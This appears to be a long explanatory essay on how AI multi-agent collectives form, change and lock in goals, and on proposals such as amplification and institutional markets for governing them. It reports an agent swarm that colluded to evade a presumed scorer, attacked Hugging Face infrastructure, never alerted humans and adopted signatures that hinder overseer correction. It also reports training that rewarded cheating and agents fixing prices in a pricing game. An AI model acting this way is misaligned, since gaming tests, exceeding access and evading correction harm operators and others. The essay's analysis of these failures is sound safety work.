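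The news recommender looks like a similar failure. The coding agent ranked the most suspicious articles first, which would be a sensible way to order a queue for fact-checkers, so it may have misunderstood what the list was for. The team got more views than the single agent, 4.1 million against 2.7 million, but its ranking formula did not include views. The extra views came from the data, in which misinformation was more popular, so they don't show that the group was pursuing traffic at any price.

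Lost information explains the loan proposal less well, because the objections reached the final document, where they became advice on how to deal with regulators. The organisation did not need a new goal either, since the bank had asked for higher profits. It acted as if complying with the specification mattered little compared with the client's profit, whereas the single agent, running the same model, acted as if compliance mattered a lot.

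Discussion can shift such weights even when every member knows everything relevant. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested copies of the same model on moral dilemmas, which they either judged alone or discussed in pairs or threes before rating them privately. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, all the models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion. People in groups shift in the same direction, mainly because they pay more attention to the outcome. The cause varied among the models, some of which became less sensitive to moral norms.

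The best candidate for a goal that belongs to the group comes from a pricing game. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no direct way to communicate, they still matched prices to the penny on a public listings board.

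Together, the sellers acted more like a single company that wanted high prices. To pass Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test, they would also have to respond to changes as such a company would, for instance by setting a new joint price when the cost of the goods rose. Anthropic does not report testing for this.

For the AI organisations, a simpler experiment could help separate the explanations. A researcher could write every constraint into every subtask and make sure each objection reached the agent responsible for the final product. If the gap then disappeared, lost information would probably be the cause. Shen and colleagues state that simple review-based remedies did not close the gap, but they give no details of those tests.

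A team that loses a constraint can do as much harm as one that never had it, but its designers can restore the constraint. Restoring a lost constraint would not break up a cartel, because its members already have all the information they need and each is doing what its own instructions reward.

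## How the goals of a running collective form and change

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, though nobody had told them to fix prices. A collective that runs for weeks has far more time to settle on aims that its designers never gave it. The group's goals may also shift as some agents stop and others multiply, even if no single agent changes its own goals.

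### Conventions that no member chose

The simplest thing a group can settle on by itself is a convention, an arbitrary pattern that each member follows because the others do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how AI agents form conventions by having them play the naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games, but its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a group, so it has no reason to aim for a letter that everyone shares.

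Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters all ended up using the same letter. This happened with all four models in the study, three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took about 15 rounds for all but the oldest Llama. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet. In a version with only two letters, agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match. Agents using a slightly more common letter match more often and so tend to keep it, which makes that letter more common still.

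Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good. This was partly because individual agents had preferences, and overwhelmingly picked A when given the whole alphabet. But groups also favoured particular letters when their members had shown no preference at the start. When Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose between Q and M, they picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. By its third game, an agent picked M about 56% of the time, and groups tended to converge on M.

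The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

So the agents were biased, but a test with an empty memory could not reveal it. A designer could have found the bias by giving a single agent every possible history and recording its choices. With two letters, each game has four possible results, so a memory of five games has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories. With ten letters, each game has 100 possible results, and the memory has 100⁵, or ten billion, possible histories. Predicting a group's conventions from its members is possible in principle, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of letters grows, even in this simple game.

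Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. The share needed varied widely between models. In Llama 3 groups that had settled on the weaker of two letters, 2% was enough, which is one agent in a group of 48. The other agents remembered only three games, which may have made them easier to sway. Overturning a convention in Llama 2 groups could take 67%, while Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In comparable laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

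A designer who has measured how well one model's conventions resist attack knows little about another model's. In some groups, a single stubborn agent could change what everyone does.

### How a group gets stuck

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave agents choices with more at stake than which letter to use, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. They ran groups of 50 agents that all used the same model. At each step, one random agent learned what all the others supported and then stated its own opinion. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps, and nobody asked them to agree.

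Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the agents' choices well in nearly every case:

*P* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

*P* is the probability that an agent supports opinion A. The number *m* is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so *P* stays between 0 and 1.

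Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, *m* is 0 and an agent supports A 69% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 90% of the group supports B, *m* is −0.8 and an agent supports A only 8% of the time. Support for B then settles at about 94%, although every member leans towards A. B keeps its majority only if it starts with more than about 72% support. If *h* were 0.3, no majority for B would last, however large.

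A group can get stuck on an opinion for about 60% of the opinion pairs for Google's Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. In one test with Google's Gemma 3, on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex, evenly divided groups moved to self-identification. De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 agents that always supported classification by biological sex. The group adopted that view and kept it after those agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

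The paper concludes that small numbers of hostile agents can permanently change a group's position, but 35 is not a small number compared with 50. Großmann also points out that an agent counts as aligned in this study when it follows its own default position. The results therefore show that a group can get stuck in a position its members would not have reached from an even start, whether or not that position is harmful. The agents only stated opinions and did not have to act on them.

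The finding about memory matters more for control. No agent remembered anything, so the group's history was stored only in what its members currently told each other. Two groups with identical members could hold opposite opinions because they had met different stubborn agents earlier. A designer who inspected the agents one by one would find no difference between the groups. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy wouldn't help, because the copy would join the majority. The designer would have to change many opinions at once, or hide them from the agents for a while.

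### How a swarm at OpenAI acquired an aim

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone. By accident, perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into in the required way.

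In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did next. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts. One agent decided that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

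No one assigned the agents the attack. They began by asking for help with their own tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they did not submit it because they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Agents with quite different tasks now had the same obstacle, so they worked together to get past the scorer and split the work into several lines of research. One led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked.

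As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Hundreds of them therefore shared an aim based on a mistaken belief, which none of their later research corrected during the period the investigators studied.

The attack spread quickly. On the morning of July 11, one agent reported a breakthrough and another confirmed that it worked. Participation then rose from about 20% to more than 90% of the 533 agents active at the time. Many newcomers joined whatever project was under way with little thought about whether it would help with their own task. This looks like the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured, but the agents also had an ordinary reason to switch, because the new approach was making progress and the old ones had stalled.

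The agents developed conventions as they worked. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever did. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea, and this time others left messages. The earliest clear case of copying the investigators found came about eight hours after that, when an agent saw someone else's mailbox and made its own, which eventually collected 124 entries. The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. One agent could claim ownership, and others could call for a halt or veto a plan. The rules worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing, and went ahead.

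Sometimes the rules restrained the group. One agent asked the board for consent to email a real researcher and request access to data. Another vetoed the email because it would have been social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. But the veto also shows that authority now lay with the group. Agents with doubts took them to the board, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

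The project also outlasted a change of leadership. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that had created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its computing budget ran down. The successor sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor. Other agents then took the lead in the attack.

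A firm that keeps pursuing profit under a new chief executive probably has a goal of its own, and by that standard the swarm's project belonged to the group. The evidence is weaker than it would be for a firm, because the successor agent had the same task as its predecessor and read its notes. Early on July 12, a large part of the swarm, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at once, and activity fell sharply. This doesn't show whether the project depended on its leaders, because so many other agents stopped at the same time.

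### What the agents wanted

The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning during the busiest hour for joining the attack. Most agents gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
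| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also relied throughout on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

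OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a simpler account, in which the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. The difference matters because a stolen solution helps only the agents with that task, while a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent on the board. According to the investigators, about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records, though the two motives were often hard to separate. The investigators' account is probably the better guide because they examined the agents' reasons in more detail.

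Most agents were still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which is true of the methods they chose. The swarm is therefore a good example of a group forming new instrumental goals, but a weaker example of a group acquiring a new final goal.

The best evidence for something more is that agents gave up their own chances to help the others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, to send back information. One agent that had promised to take part wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and went through with it after another agent pressed it to keep its word. But many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances with the scorer, so they had little to lose.

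Even slight concern for others can produce such sacrifices if the group is large enough. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing and can give it up to get information that raises the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. The others gain three expected passes and the volunteer loses 0.05, so it will volunteer if it values each other agent's success at more than a sixtieth of its own. A designer who tested the same agent with one partner might never notice that it cared about others.

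### What training contributed

Training probably explains some of this cooperation. A researcher mentioned during the investigation that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could be why they treated requests on the board as instructions. Explaining how the behaviour arose was outside the investigators' remit, and they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. As a result, nobody has published a test of how much this training mattered, such as repeating the evaluation with a model that had not received it.

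OpenAI blames the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. It also found in its records that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and earned a reward for it, so training strengthened the behaviour. The agents in the swarm had learned to persist and to take shortcuts, and at least some had learned to work together. Once they had impossible tasks and a way to talk, cheating together was a natural next step.

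The swarm's aim came from more than its history, unlike the opinions in De Marzo and colleagues' groups, which were largely a product of theirs. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, which OpenAI erased on July 6 when it replaced the system hosting the board. The company restarted its experiments the next day, and within about a day new agents were communicating again. Erasing a group's messages removes what it has agreed on but leaves its members ready to form another group.

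Designers can influence that readiness. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The company made this measurement itself, after the incident. Even with that reduction in each agent, some risk remains when tens of thousands run at once, especially if one agent's discovery can bring in hundreds of others.

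### Selection among variants

The July swarm lasted only days. Over longer periods, a collective can also change because some of its members multiply faster than others. This requires only that members differ, copies inherit the differences, and the differences affect how often members are copied.

Suppose 1% of the agents in a collective belong to a variant that gains 10% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of the variant to all other agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so after *t* generations it is

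1.1ᵗ / 99

The variant makes up 9% of the population after 24 generations, passes half in generation 49, when 1.1ᵗ first exceeds 99, and is over 99% by generation 97. Reaching half takes more than 24 years if a generation is a new model every six months, but about two days if a generation is a swarm's hourly shift of computing power to its most productive agents.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the designers wanted. The variant might be 10% more productive because it has learned a better method, or because it skips a safety check. Designers can resist this kind of drift without catching every copy. If they remove one in eleven of the variant's copies in each generation, its advantage disappears, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. A company that runs its own swarm could do that if it could recognise the variant. In a market of agents from many companies, there may be no one with the power to remove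 the copies.

Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries will produce this kind of selection. He expects organisations that hand more decisions to AI systems to tend to outcompete more cautious ones, and the systems that spread to be those good at gaining influence, including by deception. These systems would probably be selfish in the biological sense, promoting their own spread at others' expense. Großmann cites experiments with self-evolving agents as a sign that misalignment can spread as agents repeatedly adapt.

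One objection is that people decide which AI systems to copy. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the friendlier ones, and customers who dropped badly behaved AI systems would likewise select for good behaviour. Hendrycks accepts that people can shape the process, and recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what they may do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

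But people can select only on what they notice. A dog's biting is easy to see, while OpenAI's training rewarded cheating that the company identified only later. In such a case, selection favours whatever succeeds by the available measure, whether or not the work is honest. The argument is therefore strongest for useful traits that are hard to see, and much weaker for misbehaviour that customers would notice at once.

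### Drift without a villain

Selection can also work on companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch describes firms that automate their management because those that do so grow faster. They come to trade mainly with one another, and their business becomes too complicated for people to follow. Eventually they use up things people need to live, such as drinking water and breathable air. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it would reach much the same result whichever agents took part, because if one firm held back, another would take over its business.

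A critic could reply that aligned AI systems would warn their owners long before the water ran out, and that the owners could then agree on limits, as governments did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The story therefore requires either misaligned AI systems or owners who cannot agree. But owners may well fail to agree even if every system is aligned with its owner. A firm that stopped alone would lose its market and save very little water, so its AI system could honestly advise it to continue. The medicine example, in which two agents each served their own country and thirty people died, has the same structure.

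Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions depend less on people and could drift away from human interests, even if no AI system seizes power. The changes would also reinforce one another. For instance, a state funded mainly by taxes on automated firms would have more reason to make laws that suited those firms.

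One objection is that many people already keep their rights without being economically useful. Pensioners vote and draw incomes, and people who owned shares in automated firms could live on the profits. But their position depends on laws that others have reasons to uphold, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt those reasons would survive if nobody with power needed human support. The process is also slow, which would give people time to notice and respond, provided they still had the influence to do so.

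Neither argument requires the economy to be a group agent with a goal. An economy of automated firms could move steadily in a direction that no designer chose, much as market prices emerge without anyone setting them. There would then be no goal for designers to find and rewrite. Making each firm's AI systems more obedient to that firm could speed up that movement.

### Why goals might stay fixed

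Selection needs variants, and there are reasons to expect advanced AI systems to produce few of them. Bostrom argues that a capable agent has an instrumental reason to protect its goals. In a collective, it has a similar reason to protect the goals of other members. An agent that wanted the group to cure a disease would object if other members' goals began to drift.

Digital systems also have better ways to stay the same than living things do. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) explain in *AGI and Lock-In* how error correction could preserve a set of values almost indefinitely. Suppose a system stores several copies of its goals, and each symbol in each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong each year. If the system compares and repairs three copies every year, the chance that most of them are wrong about a given symbol in any year is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, the chance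 is less than one in a billion. These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the method does not protect against an intruder who changes every copy at once.

Even a perfectly preserved text can have a different effect if its readers interpret it differently, as courts have done with old constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a system could also store the minds that originally understood the text as software and run them again whenever a new question arose. It could restart its working agents from saved versions before they had time to drift. They conclude that institutions built on such AI systems could probably pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, unless something from outside stopped them.

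Shulman had described a collective of this kind in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), made up of emulations copied from one carefully chosen mind. Because the copies shared its values, each would accept deletion if that helped the group, and the group could regularly replace its members with fresh copies of the original. Shulman argued that such a superorganism would tend to outcompete looser groups because it would need little effort to prevent its members from cheating one another.

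If he is right, selection and stability are compatible, because competition between collectives could favour those that allow the least change inside them. A superorganism that began with 1% of all resources and grew 10% faster per generation than its rivals would hold half of them after the same 49 generations. The mix of goals pursued across the world would then have changed greatly, even though the superorganism's own goals had hardly changed. Shulman saw that such groups could help solve global problems that need reliable cooperation, but could also override human values.

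The swarm at OpenAI resembled a superorganism in that some agents agreed to end their own runs for the benefit of the rest. It also began to protect itself from interference. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents started to sign messages cryptographically so that others could verify the author. By July 13, at least 19 agents had posted keys for this, and the swarm had sent 429 signed messages. Agents that later found the board also adopted the practice. It was still unreliable, as at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. But a swarm that used signatures consistently would be harder to sway by adding stubborn newcomers, and harder for its designers to correct by posting messages as members.

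The case for stability also has a gap. Finnveden and colleagues show how to keep an agent or a text the same, but identical agents can still form groups that pursue different goals. De Marzo and colleagues' groups of identical members without memories could still end up with opposite opinions. Restarting every member of a collective from a trusted copy would not restore the group's original goals if the members then read a message board full of newer ones. To lock in a collective's goals, designers would have to control both its members and the information they exchange.

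Even if designers managed this, it would help only if the goals they locked in were right. If OpenAI had locked in the goals of its internal model at the end of training, error correction would have preserved the model's tendency to cheat, which the company understood only after the attack. OpenAI was able to shut the model down and lock away its files. Designers of a collective that could resist all unwanted change would have no such remedy, because the collective would treat their correction as an error and undo it.

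## Proposals for building a purpose into a collective

Designers have to give a collective goals worth keeping before they try to keep those goals fixed. Writers have proposed placing the purpose in a person whose judgement every part imitates, in the rules that connect the parts, in the human members of the group, or in a procedure for working out the goal later. Another proposal is a collective with no goal of its own.

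### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train an AI system on questions whose answers no person could judge. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of an AI assistant, and developers train the assistant to imitate the team's answers. The improved assistant helps the team answer harder questions, and the assistant then learns from those answers too.

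Suppose a mayor wants to know whether her city should build a flood barrier. She asks two helpers one question each, and each helper splits its question again, as she would:

- What would the barrier save? The helper asks how likely a serious flood is in any year (2%) and how much damage it would do ($200 million). It answers $4 million a year.
- What would the barrier cost? The helper asks about building and upkeep ($3 million a year) and about who would lose out (30 families whose homes are in the way). It answers $3 million a year and 30 homes.

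The mayor then decides whether a net gain of $1 million a year is worth moving 30 families. The work took seven copies of her judgement: her own, two helpers and the four who answered the smallest questions. If each question were split into ten, six levels deep, the work would take 1,111,111 copies.

Developers wouldn't have to run a tree that large. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained that they would train one model to imitate a person doing small tasks, then a second to imitate the person working with the first model, and so on. Each round adds a level to the tree. The final model can answer directly, and may use a quite different method from the tree's.

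Nobody writes the goal down either. Christiano and colleagues explain that it is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies. In the example, the goal is implicit in the decision to ask who would lose out and in how much weight the 30 families get. Amplification is therefore an attempt to set the collective's goals. It does little to help predict what the collective will decide, since developers would use it to get answers that the person could not have reached alone.

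The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. This suggests that training can work without an outside measure of success. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiments do not show whether people can split up real questions this way.

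### Would the person's intentions survive?

Christiano expected the aim of helping to carry over from one assistant to the next, by a kind of induction. If an assistant is trying to help a mayor, a team of the mayor and several such assistants will also try to help her, and so will a new assistant that imitates the team.

Imitation is never perfect, so each round will introduce errors. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that these errors need not build up. A corrigible assistant wants its successor to match the mayor's preferences rather than its own. Even if it is slightly wrong about what she wants, it can tell that she would like the mistake fixed. Suppose each round adds one unit of error. Without correction, the error reaches 20 after 20 rounds. If each round also removes half of the error it inherited, the total never reaches 2.

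If Christiano is right, amplification also helps to keep goals stable and to correct them. But the correction works only while the assistants remain corrigible. If one round of amplification makes them less corrigible, there is no reason to expect later rounds to reverse the damage. Christiano calls his argument simplified and informal, and accepts that corrigibility learned in training does not by itself protect against reliability failures.

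Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* disputes the induction, arguing that an agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each live for one day and pass messages, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them. If a thousand decent people each work out one part of a machine that none of them understands, being decent does not help them tell whether it is a weapon. The AI organisations that lost constraints when they divided up work had a milder version of this problem.

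He also expects that a team much cleverer than its members could learn to win their approval with answers that do not deserve it. Exact copies of a trustworthy person would avoid many of the usual dangers of training, and he finds this the most interesting part of the idea. But he thinks imitating a person exactly is harder than surpassing them, much as building a Go program that plays just like a particular master is harder than building one that beats him.

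In comments on the objections, Christiano agrees that aligned agents could together carry out a misaligned search for solutions, and that amplification works only if it can add ability without causing such a search. He hopes that a more capable overseer could examine a weaker agent's reasoning and notice harmful side effects in its proposals, and he does not rely on perfect imitation. He thinks he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether hard thinking can be divided into parts, and he wanted experiments to settle the question.

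Later evidence favoured the critics. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of AI safety via debate with human debaters and judges. On questions about physics, a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not find. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might limit amplification too. If a tree of 1,111,111 answers contained one fatal error, someone who checked 1,000 answers at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

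Accidental errors also add up. If each answer in that tree has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and any wrong answer makes the final result wrong, the final result is right only about a third of the time.

Many conclusions are more robust than this, and Barnes and Christiano think people could trust those that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. If the flood damage came to $180 million instead of $200 million, the barrier would save $3.6 million a year, which still exceeds its cost. But if a helper forgot to ask who would lose out, the mayor would receive a correct sum and never learn about the 30 families. A missing value judgement can be harder to notice than a wrong number, and this kind of error changes what the collective pursues.

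Researchers have since designed debate rules that avoid the problem in theory under certain assumptions. It is unclear whether those assumptions hold for the questions people most want answered.

### AI services without a unified agent

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that a very capable collective does not need a purpose of its own. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues summarise him as arguing that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one agent.

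In drug research, for example, one service might propose molecules, another might predict their side effects, and a third might plan a trial. The second service's task ends with its prediction, and it has no goal of making the drug succeed. People review the results and decide what happens next.

If the collective were made up of separate services, designers would only have to set a task for each one, which is much easier than setting a goal for the whole. They could also correct problems more easily, since they could replace a faulty service without expecting the others to resist. They would still find it difficult to predict what the services will do together.

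Competition may work against this arrangement. Suppose a project has 100 steps that take an AI system one minute each, and a person needs 30 minutes to approve each step. The project takes 3,100 minutes, or almost 52 hours, while an agent that needs no approval finishes in 100 minutes. A company could speed up its services by removing the approvals, but it would then have something close to an agent.

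One reply is Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument for Patchwork AGI, that several specialists may cost less than one universal model. This is a good reason to expect many specialised systems, but a weaker reason to expect them to remain only services, because a specialist can work for an agent as easily as for a person. Developers already build agents that persist at long tasks, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

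The services might also combine into a group agent that nobody intended, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better orchestrator (a program that divides a task among other agents). People might not recognise the change at first.

Tomašev and colleagues describe an orchestrator that produces a financial report. It sends one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse them. This group has no goal beyond the report. But suppose its owner tells the orchestrator to raise an investment fund's returns and lets it change its methods based on the results. The group could now behave like an agent that wants money, even if the agent extracting figures does exactly what it did before. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a collective that sets its own objectives and hires human experts only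 for narrow tasks.

They suggest watching for such groups by tracking the hardest tasks that any combination of agents can complete and by looking for stable, closely connected clusters. These signs are better evidence of growing ability than of a goal. To learn about the group's goals, a designer would have to change its circumstances and see how it responded, as in Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test. Designers could also stop services from adapting to one another, which would make an unintended agent less likely, but the network would lose much of its usefulness.

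### Institutions for AI agents

If groups of agents are likely to form anyway, designers could try to shape their behaviour through rules. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas compare the usual way of aligning a model, training it on human feedback, to a parent correcting a child. They think this cannot scale to billions of agents, and recommend "institutional alignment" instead. Human societies rely on institutions as well as virtuous individuals. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. AI systems could likewise have defined roles, and some could check others. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias.

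In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three rival AI services that reserve restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to improve its users' chances of a table, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system does its job well by its own standard, yet hundreds of people cannot get dinner while fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

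A no-show fee could prevent this. If a phantom booking is worth $5 to a user, a fee of more than $5 would make it a net loss. The booking services would still act only for their own users, but together they would no longer leave tables empty.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a market governed by such rules. Agents would trade in a sandbox, a controlled environment separated from the open internet and the financial system. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and permission to do only what its registered role required. Agents would pay for harm they caused others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text 95% identical to what was already there. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity that became dangerous.

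Agents would also deposit a stake before taking on important work, and lose it if they behaved badly. Suppose a seller can gain $1,000 by joining a price cartel, and overseers catch 20% of such sellers. The stake has to exceed $5,000 to make joining unprofitable on average, since 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. If the sellers coordinate by watching one another's public prices instead of exchanging messages, overseers might catch only 2%. The stake would then have to exceed $50,000, which honest sellers might be unable to afford.

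Institutions can change a group's aims without changing what its members ultimately want, but they leave a good deal to the members:

| Tool | What it can fix | What it leaves to the members |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Who may see, do or approve what | Whether they use their authority honestly |
| Incentives | Which instrumental goals pay off | Their final goals, and harms that nobody priced |
| Monitoring and shutdown | How long bad behaviour lasts | Whether they hide it or evade the order to stop |

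Incentives also work only on agents with something to lose. Many of OpenAI's agents believed they had already spoiled their chances in the test, so a threatened penalty would probably not have deterred them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that institutions cannot replace good members. They would require each agent to be aligned, resistant to manipulation and easy to interrupt before it could join the market. Shen and colleagues' results support this, since the members' instructions affected ethics more than the organisation's structure did.

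The proposal's greatest strength is that overseers could correct agents without understanding their goals, by revoking an agent's identity or halting trading. Rules also make some behaviour easier to predict, but they may not stay effective. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any known limit, so they suggest that overseers hide some of the limits, as auditors do. Selection could also favour agents that skip safety checks, unless buyers will pay more for certified ones.

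The framework has four layers: market rules, requirements for agents, monitoring, and outside regulation. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous behaviour and the layers fail independently, one case in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a single cause defeats every layer in 1% of cases, at least one case in 100 gets through. Such a cause could exist because somebody has to run the central infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the collective itself, could take it over and use the safeguards for their own purposes.

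Somebody also has to build good institutions in time. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) classifies agent economies by whether anybody designed them and how open they are to the outside world. By default, an agent economy would be unplanned and open. Designers who seal one off will lose some of its value, since agents are useful mostly for what they can do outside it. Many of the measures the paper proposes are not yet fully developed.

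A critic might prefer a single aligned superintelligence to a crowd of agents that could collude or race to the bottom. Trivedi and colleagues reply that the single system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other AI systems, and that nothing would check it if its alignment were slightly wrong. They are right that a single system would need institutions too, but this doesn't show that institutions could control members far more capable than the people who wrote the rules.

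An institution can also run without any of its members knowing its purpose. To show that institutions can be more intelligent than their members, Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. The example also raises a concern about control, because a scribe who did his job perfectly would not have noticed if the system had begun to serve a different purpose.

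### Collectives made of people

AI members of a collective may not share human values, so designers could use human members instead. In an essay for VentureBeat, Louis Rosenberg argues that connecting large groups of people could produce a collective superintelligence in which human values are "inherent at every level". Rosenberg founded Unanimous AI, which develops such systems, in 2014, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

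Conversation works best in groups of about four to seven, so his method divides a large group into many small ones. Each small group includes an AI agent that joins the discussion to share a neighbouring group's ideas. Information can then spread through thousands of people, much as a movement spreads through a school of fish.

In one test, 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. They first answered a survey, and the same people also discussed the question for four minutes in 47 linked groups. The jar held 659 gumballs:

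| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Average individual | 361 (55%) |
| ChatGPT | 279 (42%) |
| Mean of all survey answers | 163 (25%) |
| Linked groups | 82 (12%) |

The linked groups did well, though people may also have improved because they were considering the jar a second time. The ChatGPT model is long out of date, so its score doesn't show how human groups would compare with AI today. The test also measured accuracy, not values. Everyone guessing the number of gumballs in a jar wants to find the correct answer, whereas a decision such as whether to close a factory can benefit some members at others' expense.

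Human institutions are a much better test of the claim about values, and they count against it. In 2016, American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because employees trying to meet sales targets had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. People worked at every level of the bank, and most of them presumably thought it wrong to deceive customers. Evans and colleagues note that no individual member can fully control how a company or state acts. The discursive dilemma shows that even a vote can commit a group to something that every member opposes.

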